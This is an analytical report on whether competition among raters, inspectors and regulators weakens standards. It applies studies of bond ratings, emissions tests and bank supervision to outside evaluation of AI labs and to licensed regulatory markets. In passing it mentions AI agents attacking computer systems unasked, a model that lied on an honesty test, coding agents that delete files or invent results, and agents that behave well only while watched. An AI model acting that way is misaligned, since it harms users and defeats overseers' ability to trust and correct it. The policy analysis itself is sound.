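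Issuers did not get these results by dropping a strict agency, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think accuracy had become less profitable. Careful analysis costs an agency money now and brings in business later by building its reputation. If a rival is likely to take some of that later business, the agency has less reason to pay for the analysis. This would be adaptation without selection, because the strict agencies kept rating the same companies but became less strict.

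Fitch did not enter industries at random. It might have grown fastest in booming industries, where companies deserved better ratings. Becker and Milbourn found almost no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profits. They also found that accounting figures predicted defaults equally well whether or not Fitch had a large market share, which suggests that Fitch had not moved into industries that were hard to judge. But the default test relies on fewer than 200 defaults, and some unmeasured cause could still explain the pattern. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reopened the question of whether competition itself inflated the ratings, using the same measure of Fitch's market share.

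Evidence from other kinds of rating is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite evidence that S&P's entry into rating insurance companies made those ratings more informative.

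### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State requires emissions tests for cars but leaves the testing to private businesses, such as repair shops, petrol stations and dealers. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study, so businesses can't compete by charging less, but they can still attract drivers by passing their cars. The test fee is worth much less to them than a loyal customer's repair work, which came to more than $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

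In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, then compared pass rates for cars of the same model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival turned about one in every 80 failures into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals. They estimate that there would have been at least 39,000 more failures over the four years if no station had had a rival nearby.

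A driver whose car failed inspection was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more rivals were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

Several comparisons suggest that stations were lenient because they risked losing customers. Nearby rivals did not increase leniency at stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Stations in their first year, which had few regular customers, reacted to rivals several times as strongly as established ones.

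The design of the test also mattered. These cars have a computer that records faults, and a mechanic can erase the record just before a test. The computer then shows some checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars. More competition raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. A small change in the rules therefore seems to have removed most of the leniency that competition produced.

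Stricter limits may achieve much less if inspectors can still manipulate the result. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly. They warn that their results do not prove causation, because stations choose where to open. Nearby mechanics might teach each other how to cheat, for example, although this would not easily explain why luxury cars were an exception. Government checks did not eliminate the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, and inspected every station at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

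### Bank supervision

Public agencies with no profit motive can also differ in strictness. An American bank can operate under a national or a state charter. State-chartered banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), and a worse rating can raise the bank's insurance costs and limit its expansion.

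This rotation makes state and federal examiners easier to compare, because they apply the same rules to the same bank and alternate on a fixed schedule. Most regulators are harder to compare. If banks with a lenient regulator look weak, the regulator may have let them weaken, or weak banks may have chosen it.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) analysed these ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades, so state examiners often reversed federal decisions. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during federal examiners' turns, but they did not slow their lending.

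To test whether stricter examiners were also more accurate, Agarwal and colleagues looked at which banks later got into trouble. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of the bank becoming a "problem bank". States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. But these are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that the ideal number of problem banks is probably not zero. They wrote in 2013 that inconsistent supervision harms regulation, but in the abstract of the version published in 2014, also called *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote only that it "may" do so.

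The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), had objected to an earlier draft. It said that state and federal examiners share information and often decide ratings together, so it makes little sense to attribute a rating to one side. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be right, because local supervisors may understand local conditions better. But coordination should make the two sides' ratings more alike, so it does not easily explain a consistent gap. The point about local knowledge is stronger, and the link to later problem banks only partly rebuts it.

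CSBS also argued, with good reason, that federal supervisors were not very strict with the largest banks. In November 2008 the national bank supervisor nearly had to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of cash, yet it rated Citigroup's ability to meet its immediate obligations only a 3, on a scale where 5 is the worst.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the local economy had the largest effect on the states' leniency. When unemployment in a state rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones widened by about half, possibly because state officials feared that a crackdown would cost jobs. Poorly trained and inexperienced staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for bribery or the hope of a job in banking as explanations. State examiners were stricter where more of them went on to jobs in finance, perhaps because those states had hired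 better people.

A bank can choose its charter, but not which examiner comes next. Agarwal and colleagues found that more banks opened in or moved to states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones. The study shows that supervisors with identical rules can differ enough to make switching worthwhile, but not that states became lenient in order to attract banks.

### Countrywide's change of regulator

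Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched federal regulators in 2007. Its bank had a national charter, so the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised it, while the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. Countrywide applied to turn the bank into a thrift, a type of savings bank, which would put both companies under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS approved the move on 5 March 2007 (*OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007), and it took effect a week later.

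Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single main regulator for efficiency (National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*). Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the new thrift charter suited a business built on property lending (National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*).

The official inquiry into the financial crisis gave a different explanation, which Agarwal and colleagues summarise. The OCC had been looking more closely at Countrywide's property valuations, and the Federal Reserve disliked its option mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. HousingWire relayed a report that the new regulator also had looser capital reserve requirements. These accounts are compatible, because Countrywide could have wanted both less paperwork and less scrutiny.

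The regulators also had something at stake. The switch moved $88.9 billion of assets, and American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* described it as a win for one agency and a loss for the other two. In *Neglect and Inaction*, the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, made the broader accusation that the thrift regulator and the OCC both relied on fees from banks, had come to see banks as customers, and hesitated to take action that might drive them away.

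Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) only shortly before the crisis, so the new regulator cannot have caused the risky lending of earlier years. The case is better evidence that a company under pressure will look for a more sympathetic regulator and may find one. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed that failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight. Congress later abolished the OTS and transferred its supervision of thrifts to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

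### The conditions that lowered standards

The table compares the three industries with AI.

| | Bond ratings | Emissions tests | Bank supervision | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The issuer | The driver | Banks pay state supervisors; the Federal Reserve and FDIC do not charge for examinations | Often the lab; sometimes donors or governments |
| Who can switch | Issuers can add an agency but not escape the two largest | Any driver | Banks, by changing charter | Labs, which can often do without an assessor |
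| How visible leniency is | Mainly through later defaults | Hidden unless the state catches it | Hidden from the public, because ratings are confidential | Partly visible if assessors disclose their terms |
| When harm appears | Often years later | Gradually, as air pollution | Often in a recession | Within days for some failures, perhaps years for the worst |

In emissions testing, stations with rivals were more lenient because drivers could switch to another station. Payment alone cannot explain the difference, since drivers also paid at stations without rivals. Competition had little effect where customers could not or would not leave.

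The main problem with bond ratings was probably the combination of issuers paying for them and feedback being slow. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work improved under competition. Investors pay stock analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may go untested for ten years or more. Because the two industries differ in both payment and feedback, the comparison does not show which matters more. An experiment in Gujarat, India, in which researchers assigned auditors to factories, provides better evidence about payment.

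State bank supervisors were lenient mainly because they had a stake in the local economy and too little expertise. Agarwal and colleagues also found that they were more lenient towards larger banks. The higher fees those banks pay could explain this, but larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. The leniency probably lasted longer because the ratings were secret, so depositors could not compare state and federal ratings.

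In both emissions testing and bank supervision, inspectors were most lenient where the rules gave them leeway. A mechanic could exploit the second incomplete check on an older car, and a bank examiner had to judge the quality of management. These studies are not a random sample, and competition has made some environmental labels and product rules stricter. The conditions above are therefore a better guide to AI than the number of industries in which standards fell.

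### How AI compares

AI labs have much more bargaining power than most of the customers in these studies. A rating agency has thousands of issuers, and a testing station loses little business when one driver leaves. An assessor of the most advanced models has about five possible clients and could lose a large part of its income or access if one of them left. Assessors could therefore face stronger pressure to be lenient than Becker and Milbourn or Bennett and colleagues measured.

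Fees matter little to labs, so an assessor gains little by charging less but could gain a lot by being fast or undemanding, as with New York's fixed-price vehicle tests. Accenture also earns money by installing Claude, so it is like a garage that hopes to keep a driver's repair business.

Labs also control most of the evidence. S&P and Moody's can rate a company's bonds from its public accounts, even if the company refuses to cooperate. But the issuer of a structured product, which bundles mortgages or other loans, can avoid a rating by withholding information. An unreleased AI model is more like a structured product. Becker and Milbourn did not study structured products, so the effect they found came from a market in which issuers had relatively little control over who rated them.

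Some harms from AI could take longer to appear than a bond default, and there may be too few of them to check assessors' judgements against. Becker and Milbourn could check ratings against nearly 200 defaults. An assessor who says that a model is unlikely to help with a pandemic weapon might be wrong for years without anyone knowing. Mistakes about a model's safeguards are found quickly, because users try to get around them as soon as the model is released. Competition should therefore do less damage to tests that outsiders can repeat than to judgements about rare catastrophes.

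One of the main differences is that journalists and researchers examine how AI labs test their models, while newspapers rarely report on a garage that passes a dirty car. Their scrutiny encourages strict testing when they can see the terms of a test, such as the four days SecureBio had with Astra. But public attention also makes a favourable report more valuable, and Becker and Milbourn found that ratings were most inflated for the companies that cared most about them.

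The studies of ratings and emissions tests also suggest that the shortage of qualified assessors helps keep assessments strict for now. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings were more accurate when two agencies dominated, and the first nearby rival had the largest effect on testing stations. But the shortage could ease as the White House accord and Illinois's law draw new firms into the market. If these firms behave like New York's new stations, they will be especially sensitive to competition.

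Having few competitors protects AI assessors less than it protected a testing station with no rivals, because drivers had to take a test somewhere, whereas a lab can often legally refuse an outside assessment. Even the world's only qualified assessor could not insist on 20 days of testing if the lab was free to release its model without any. Until more laws require assessments, labs' freedom to skip them will favour lenient terms.

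Nonprofits with a safety mission have no real equivalent among rating agencies or testing stations. METR takes no money from labs, and many of its staff presumably joined because they worry about AI. Both make it more likely to be strict. But the state supervisors in the bank study were public servants with a duty to keep banks safe, and they were still lenient when strictness threatened something else they cared about. A nonprofit might likewise be lenient to keep its access to a lab's next model.

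## Reasons for a lab to choose the stricter standard

A lab that hires an assessor usually wants to convince someone, such as a nervous customer or a regulator, that its model is safe. An assessor who approves every model convinces nobody, so labs have at least one selfish reason to prefer a strict one. New York drivers don't have this reason, because they only need their cars to pass inspection, and nobody thinks better of a car because a strict garage tested it.

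### Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) works out when that reason is strong enough to matter. In the model, a sponsor with a product or idea to promote chooses a certifier, who examines it and either endorses or refuses it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. In AI, the sponsor would be a lab, the certifier an assessor or standard-setter, and the users the lab's customers. A tougher certifier is more likely to refuse, but users trust its endorsement more.

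Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write the product's value to users as U = a + b + c. The first term, a, is the strength that everyone can see. The second, b, is hidden quality, which neither the sponsor nor the users know but the certifier discovers. The third, c, stands for the sponsor's concessions to users, such as cheaper patent licences or, for a lab, extra safeguards. Concessions lower the sponsor's profit, π(c). The certifier cares about users but also gives the sponsor's profit a weight of α, so it endorses the product when

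a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0.

A certifier with α = 0 cares only about users, while one with a high α will endorse a product that is bad for users if it makes the sponsor enough money. Users know α, so they can work out the average b of the products a certifier endorses, and they adopt an endorsed product if that average plus a + c is at least zero. The sponsor chooses α and its concessions c to maximise its profit multiplied by the chance of endorsement. The main result is that a sponsor whose product looks weaker (a lower a) chooses a tougher certifier (a lower α) and makes larger concessions.

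An invented example shows why. Suppose there are no concessions, each lab's profit is 10, and b is equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10. One lab's customers are slightly sceptical (a = −2), so they will buy an endorsed model only if endorsed models have an average b of at least 2. The certifier must therefore refuse every model with b below −6, which is one in five. Another lab's customers are much more sceptical (a = −6) and need an average of at least 6, so its certifier must refuse every model with b below 2, which is three in five. In the formula, the more trusted lab chooses a certifier with α = 0.8 and the less trusted lab chooses one with α = 0.4.

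Each lab picks the certifier most favorable to it that its customers will still believe, rather than the one that would serve them best. A certifier that cared only about users would refuse three in five of the trusted lab's models and four in five of the other lab's. A lab whose customers would buy its model anyway (a ≥ 0) can pick a certifier that refuses nothing.

The leading labs are close to that last case. Customers already buy from them without proof that their safeguards against bioweapons would hold, so a lab does not need a tough assessor to make a sale. The model fits better when a lab has lost some trust. OpenAI chose METR and three other well-regarded assessors a few months after its agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. But by then OpenAI had also promised to match a rival's offer, so the incident may not have been the reason.

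The lab's reason to choose the stricter certifier depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is, as did the result in the earlier numerical example with standards A and B. If the distrusted lab's customers mistook a certifier with α = 0.8 for one with α = 0.4, the lab could use the more lenient certifier and raise its chance of endorsement from 40% to 60%. Its customers would keep buying and lose 2 on average.

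Secrecy about refusals weakens the result too. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole studied sellers who can apply to more than one certifier. Under some conditions, the sellers start with a demanding certifier that keeps its refusals secret, and settle for an easier one if refused. METR's pilot let companies leave silently, so a lab could have done much the same.

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. As the theory predicts, bodies that leaned towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and sponsors took more mature technologies to them. These are correlations, and the concessions were mostly about patents. The link between a body's leanings and its demands was also weaker in fields with few competing bodies. According to the theory, a user-friendly body in such a field may ask for less to attract strong applicants. AI has few qualified assessors, and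 this may be why METR accepted less from OpenAI than it had proposed.

### What customers notice

Business customers' wish for reassurance helps to explain why several labs hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Cases in which customers pushed a lab towards stricter protection against catastrophe are much harder to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has good reason to publicise such cases, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he writes only that customers "sometimes" reward responsible practices.

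On biological weapons, however, customers seem to push labs toward the looser standard. Anthropic's filters are so strict that they block many harmless questions. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising more permissive models. He says Anthropic will keep the filters anyway.

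The biologists are being reasonable. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause $1 trillion of damage, and a filter would halve that chance. The filter would save the world $50 million a year on average. A research company that would suffer a millionth of the damage would gain only $50 a year, and could lose more than that the first time the filter interrupts a day's work.

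Even a customer who cared about everyone else would struggle to reward the safer lab. With or without the filter, the year would almost certainly pass without a disaster, so the customer could not learn from experience whether the filter worked. By contrast, customers notice within days when a model is unreliable. If a coding agent deletes files or invents results, a competitor can win the account by fixing the problem.

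Some faults that annoy customers also matter for catastrophic risk. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that ignores its instructions, and a lab that trains this out of its agents may make them less likely to cause a catastrophe. But customers can reward only the behaviour they see, so they would be just as satisfied with an agent that behaved well only while someone was watching.

The public can reward a lab for acting on principle if the story is simple enough. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Choosing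 20 days of testing over four would be much less likely to attract downloads, because people can follow a dispute about weapons more easily than one about testing time.

### Insurers, courts and governments

Insurers have a financial interest in strict standards, and one helps to fund AVERI. But there is no public evidence that an insurer has yet prompted a leading lab to choose a stricter standard or assessor. A lab can usually operate without an insurer's cover unless a law requires it.

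There is no clear case of a court having this effect either. A lab's lawyers may well prefer a standard that would hold up in court, but they would keep that reasoning private. No lab could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit also deters labs less than the full harm would justify. Amodei supports keeping existing liability rules but says they are not enough alone. Zvi quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

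Governments have the best record of getting labs to adopt stricter standards. Most leading labs signed the EU's code once a binding law backed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute also complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

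A law can also make a lab more cautious about what it promises. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so the law's fines do not cover the promises in it. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

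### The California effect

Strict rules in one place can raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022) describes how California's strict rules often spread to other jurisdictions. The state's car market is too large for a carmaker to abandon. Once the company has designed a cleaner car for California, it may find it cheaper to sell the same car everywhere, and it loses little if other states copy the rule.

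International evidence partly supports this. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an introduction to ten essays on globalisation and regulation, reports that nearly all scholars who have studied the question dispute the popular belief in a race to the bottom. On balance, it finds some movement towards stricter rules, but also lasting differences between countries. In the car industry, developing countries that export to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards at home, according to *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, the first large study to separate the results by trading partner. Greenhill and co-authors found a similar pattern in labour rights, where the rights in a country's export markets mattered more than how much it traded.

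California's own influence may be narrower than the term "California effect" suggests. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked beyond cars to what states' rules cost companies in pollution control between 1977 and 1994. They found "at best a minor role for California". A company that sells products in California does not have to meet the state's chimney rules at its factories elsewhere, so it can keep a dirty chimney in one state and a clean one in another.

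AI resembles the car in some ways and the chimney in others. When a lab spends a month testing a model's safeguards for European regulators, the results also apply to the same model sold in America, so running a separate, shorter test for Americans would save nothing. Tests before release could therefore spread as car designs did. Filters, incident reports and legal promises are easier to vary by country, and a lab could keep the stricter versions for the markets that require them.

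The California effect is weak support for letting labs pick their own standards. Carmakers accepted the strict rule because they could not sell in the state without meeting it. If California had let them choose between its limits and looser ones written by the industry, they would have had no reason to design the cleaner car.

### Competing environmental labels

Environmental labels are closer to voluntary AI standards, because a company can choose a strict label, a lax one or none. *Competing Environmental Labels*, by Fischer and Lyon, models this choice when the organizations that write the labels' standards also react to each other, unlike the certifiers in Lerner and Tirole's model.

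In Fischer and Lyon's model, each company decides how much to reduce its environmental damage. Some can do it more cheaply than others. Customers pay more for products with a stricter label, though each further improvement adds less to the price. A nonprofit chooses the standard that produces the largest total improvement, while an industry association chooses the one that produces the most profit. If the nonprofit sets a higher standard, each company that adopts the label reduces its damage more, but fewer companies adopt it.

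The table gives the results for a simple case in which companies' costs are spread evenly over a range.

| | Nonprofit's standard | Companies using it | Industry's standard | Companies using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit label alone | 9.0 | 15.6% | None | None |
| Industry label alone | None | None | 2.16 | 43.2% |
| Both labels | 9.0 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% |

With both labels on the market, the industry label's standard is about 30% lower than if it were the only label. The nonprofit keeps its standard but loses nearly half its companies. But the lax industry label also attracts companies that would otherwise have done nothing, so the environmental benefit is exactly the same as with the nonprofit label alone. It is about 50% greater than with the industry label alone, so adding a strict label to a market with a lax one is clearly worthwhile.

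Fischer and Lyon then simulated many other patterns of cost and price. The industry always loosened its standard in response to competition. The nonprofit sometimes tightened its standard and sometimes loosened it. Whenever it loosened, the environment did worse than with the nonprofit label alone. In one simulation the nonprofit's share of companies fell from 80% to 20%. These results all assume that labels are completely accurate and that customers understand them perfectly, so better-informed customers would not necessarily save a strict standard.

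Competition between labels helped most when a few companies could improve cheaply and most could not, because some companies that would not have adopted the strict label then adopted the lax one. Competition did harm when a strict label alone could have attracted most of the industry. The leading AI labs look more like the second case, since all of them could afford a month of outside testing, and a lax standard would mainly attract labs that might have accepted a strict one. Smaller developers are more like the first case, and for them a modest standard may be the realistic alternative to having none.

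However, a model that assumes a very large number of companies is a poor match for five labs. *Competing eco-labels and product market competition* (Li, 2016) assumed only two companies and found that competition between an industry label and a nonprofit label may leave the environmental benefit unchanged. Practitioners have also objected to the pessimistic reading. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, part of an exchange with Lyon, argues that stricter nonprofit labels do not always have the greatest impact.

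Forestry shows that a strict label can survive a laxer rival. Environmental groups, including Greenpeace, started the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993. The American timber industry launched a more flexible alternative a year later. By 2012, the council's label covered 143 million hectares, while the industry's label and others in the same umbrella organization covered 232 million. The environmental groups had campaigned hard against the industry label, and in 2005 some of them ran a full-page newspaper advertisement comparing it to a fox guarding a henhouse. A strict AI standard might need supporters equally willing to attack its rivals in public.

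### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has built its strategy on the hope that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company set out to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make labs compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He also accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

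Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible because a lab immediately feels the loss of a sought-after researcher. But Amodei does not name the practices or the companies in that account, and Zvi suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

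Employees can also apply pressure by leaving. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon had resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested and that his posts drew more than 100 million views. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Amodei's stated reasons were the faster pace of AI research and the incident at OpenAI, so the resignation may have affected only the timing.

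Sam Altman quickly promised to adopt the same idea at OpenAI (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*), though no law required it. This is probably the clearest example of one lab copying another's stricter practice, although OpenAI later gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Zvi thinks labs found full access expensive and awkward because they have trade secrets to protect. In an earlier, slower example, Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023 and Meta published one 17 months later.

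Leaders who fear a catastrophe may choose a stricter standard than customers demand, even if it slows their company down. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. He says Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June to release them generally, while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks, and that it probably lost a good part of its lead by waiting. In November it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)). Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay.

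These decisions are good evidence that leaders can make their lab stricter. But the same fear can make them hurry. If Amodei believes his rivals are less careful, he has a reason to stay ahead of them, and he says the race to the top works best for the company in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low, so rivals who copy both its speed and its precautions could leave everyone worse off.

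In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown might suit the leader, which is a reason to let someone else write the rules even if the proposal is right.

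### The labs' retreat from their own pledges

The hardest evidence for Anthropic to explain is the change to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic once promised in the policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It now says it will delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. If two equally advanced labs had such a policy, neither would have to delay.

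Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can weaken the tests that trigger it, and a lab that keeps the rule on paper may be no safer than one that drops it.

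The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the companies cited what competitors might do. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. This could have made the grades harsher, but it matters less for the finding about pledges because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

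Other labs kept rules they had written but interpreted them generously. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting its own requirement for safeguards against misaligned behaviour. It said the wording was ambiguous and covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

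Gallagher concludes that rules written by the labs themselves will converge on the weakest. There is better evidence that the rules are weakening than that they are converging. In the institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic still received a C+ and xAI failed, and Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth. The labs' documents also became more detailed while four of the labs backed away from commitments to pause. The labs seem willing to compete on reports, tests and outside access, which cost relatively little and are visible to outsiders, but they have been much less willing to keep a promise that could give a rival the lead.

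Anthropic's six-week delay is an exception, and it came after the retreat. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but they did not announce a matching delay. Amodei no longer expects example and competition to be enough, if he ever did. In the essay announcing the delay, he argued that only legislation could ensure that every lab complied.

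## Licensed competition between private verifiers

A law could require every lab to hire an outside verifier and still let the lab look for a lenient one. Some proposals would let labs choose their verifier but try to keep lenient ones off the market. The government would license private verifiers, each lab would have to hire one, and a verifier that did poor work would lose its licence.

### How a regulatory market works

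Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed this for AI in 2019 and called it a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give an updated version that starts from two weaknesses in current policy. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules that keep pace with AI. Industry standards bodies have the skill, but they are not accountable to voters. An international document on bias in AI, for example, offers statistical measures of a problem that legislators, judges and juries handle elsewhere in the economy. Hadfield and Clark would have governments decide what regulation must achieve and let private regulators work out how to achieve it. (Anthropic would be among the companies buying this oversight, so Clark has a stake in the design.)

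The process begins with a public goal. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a testing company's work should justify "high confidence" that a model would withstand the best available attempts to make it help terrorists produce dangerous toxins.

The government then announces when it will start granting licences and the date by which every developer of advanced models must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts judges the applicants. It decides what counts as high confidence, gives applicants early guidance, and raises or refines its requirements as testing improves.

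Each lab buys oversight from a licensed private regulator. The lab can compare regulators on price and efficiency, and it can switch between them. The contract gives the regulator authority over the lab, and the government can also empower the regulator to collect fines. The regulator might write rules and send inspectors, or build technology, such as software that automatically searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Hadfield and Clark care most about this technology. They think that investors will fund it only if a market exists, and that governments are bad at inventing it.

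Finally, the government measures each private regulator's results. For self-driving cars, it could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients. A regulator whose clients did badly could face new conditions, suspension or the loss of its licence. The threat is believable only if the government can do without any one regulator, so there must be several, and clients must be able to switch between them easily. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share if necessary.

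### The answer to the fear of leniency

Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve the public goal, because a regulator that missed the goal would lose its licence. In the earlier example, the lab chose the lenient standard B over standard A because B was cheap. A working licence system would remove B from the market, and the lab would choose among versions of A.

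Proponents of licensing private regulators accept that a regulator may help its clients cheat because it wants their business, but they argue that supervision becomes easier. A government might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and it could compare what they told it. Each regulator would also have a reason to expose a rival that was winning customers by cheating.

Hadfield and Clark discuss two cases in which private checking failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and had legal protection from the consequences of their errors. Before the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator had far too little money to supervise the checks it relied on. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments must pay for proper oversight and hire their own technical experts. They say that a regulatory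 market cannot create the political will to do this.

New York's emissions tests are a less encouraging precedent. The state audited testing stations and revoked licences, but stations with more rivals were still more lenient. There is no sign that the stations kept one another honest, as Hadfield and Clark hope private verifiers would. Licensing may reduce leniency but not eliminate it.

The most advanced AI also lacks two conditions that the proposal relies on. The first is a large number of developers. Watching five or ten regulators is no easier than watching five labs, and Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators will be difficult to sustain where only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. The second is harm that occurs often enough to measure. A government can count car accidents every month, but it cannot wait for several biological attacks to learn which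 testing company was careless. The expert group would have to judge the testing companies' methods instead, which requires much of the technical skill that the proposal assumes the government lacks.

### A game with regulators and AI companies

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to examine how a government should reward private regulators. The model has two groups of players, regulators and AI companies, and the government sets the rewards.

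A regulator moves first. It can invest in good tools and staff, which costs it 1 unit of profit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company in the main example. Or it can save the money and catch nobody. Companies see this choice before they make their own. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator has invested. The last strategy is awkward for regulators because a company that uses it is safe whenever its regulator could catch it.

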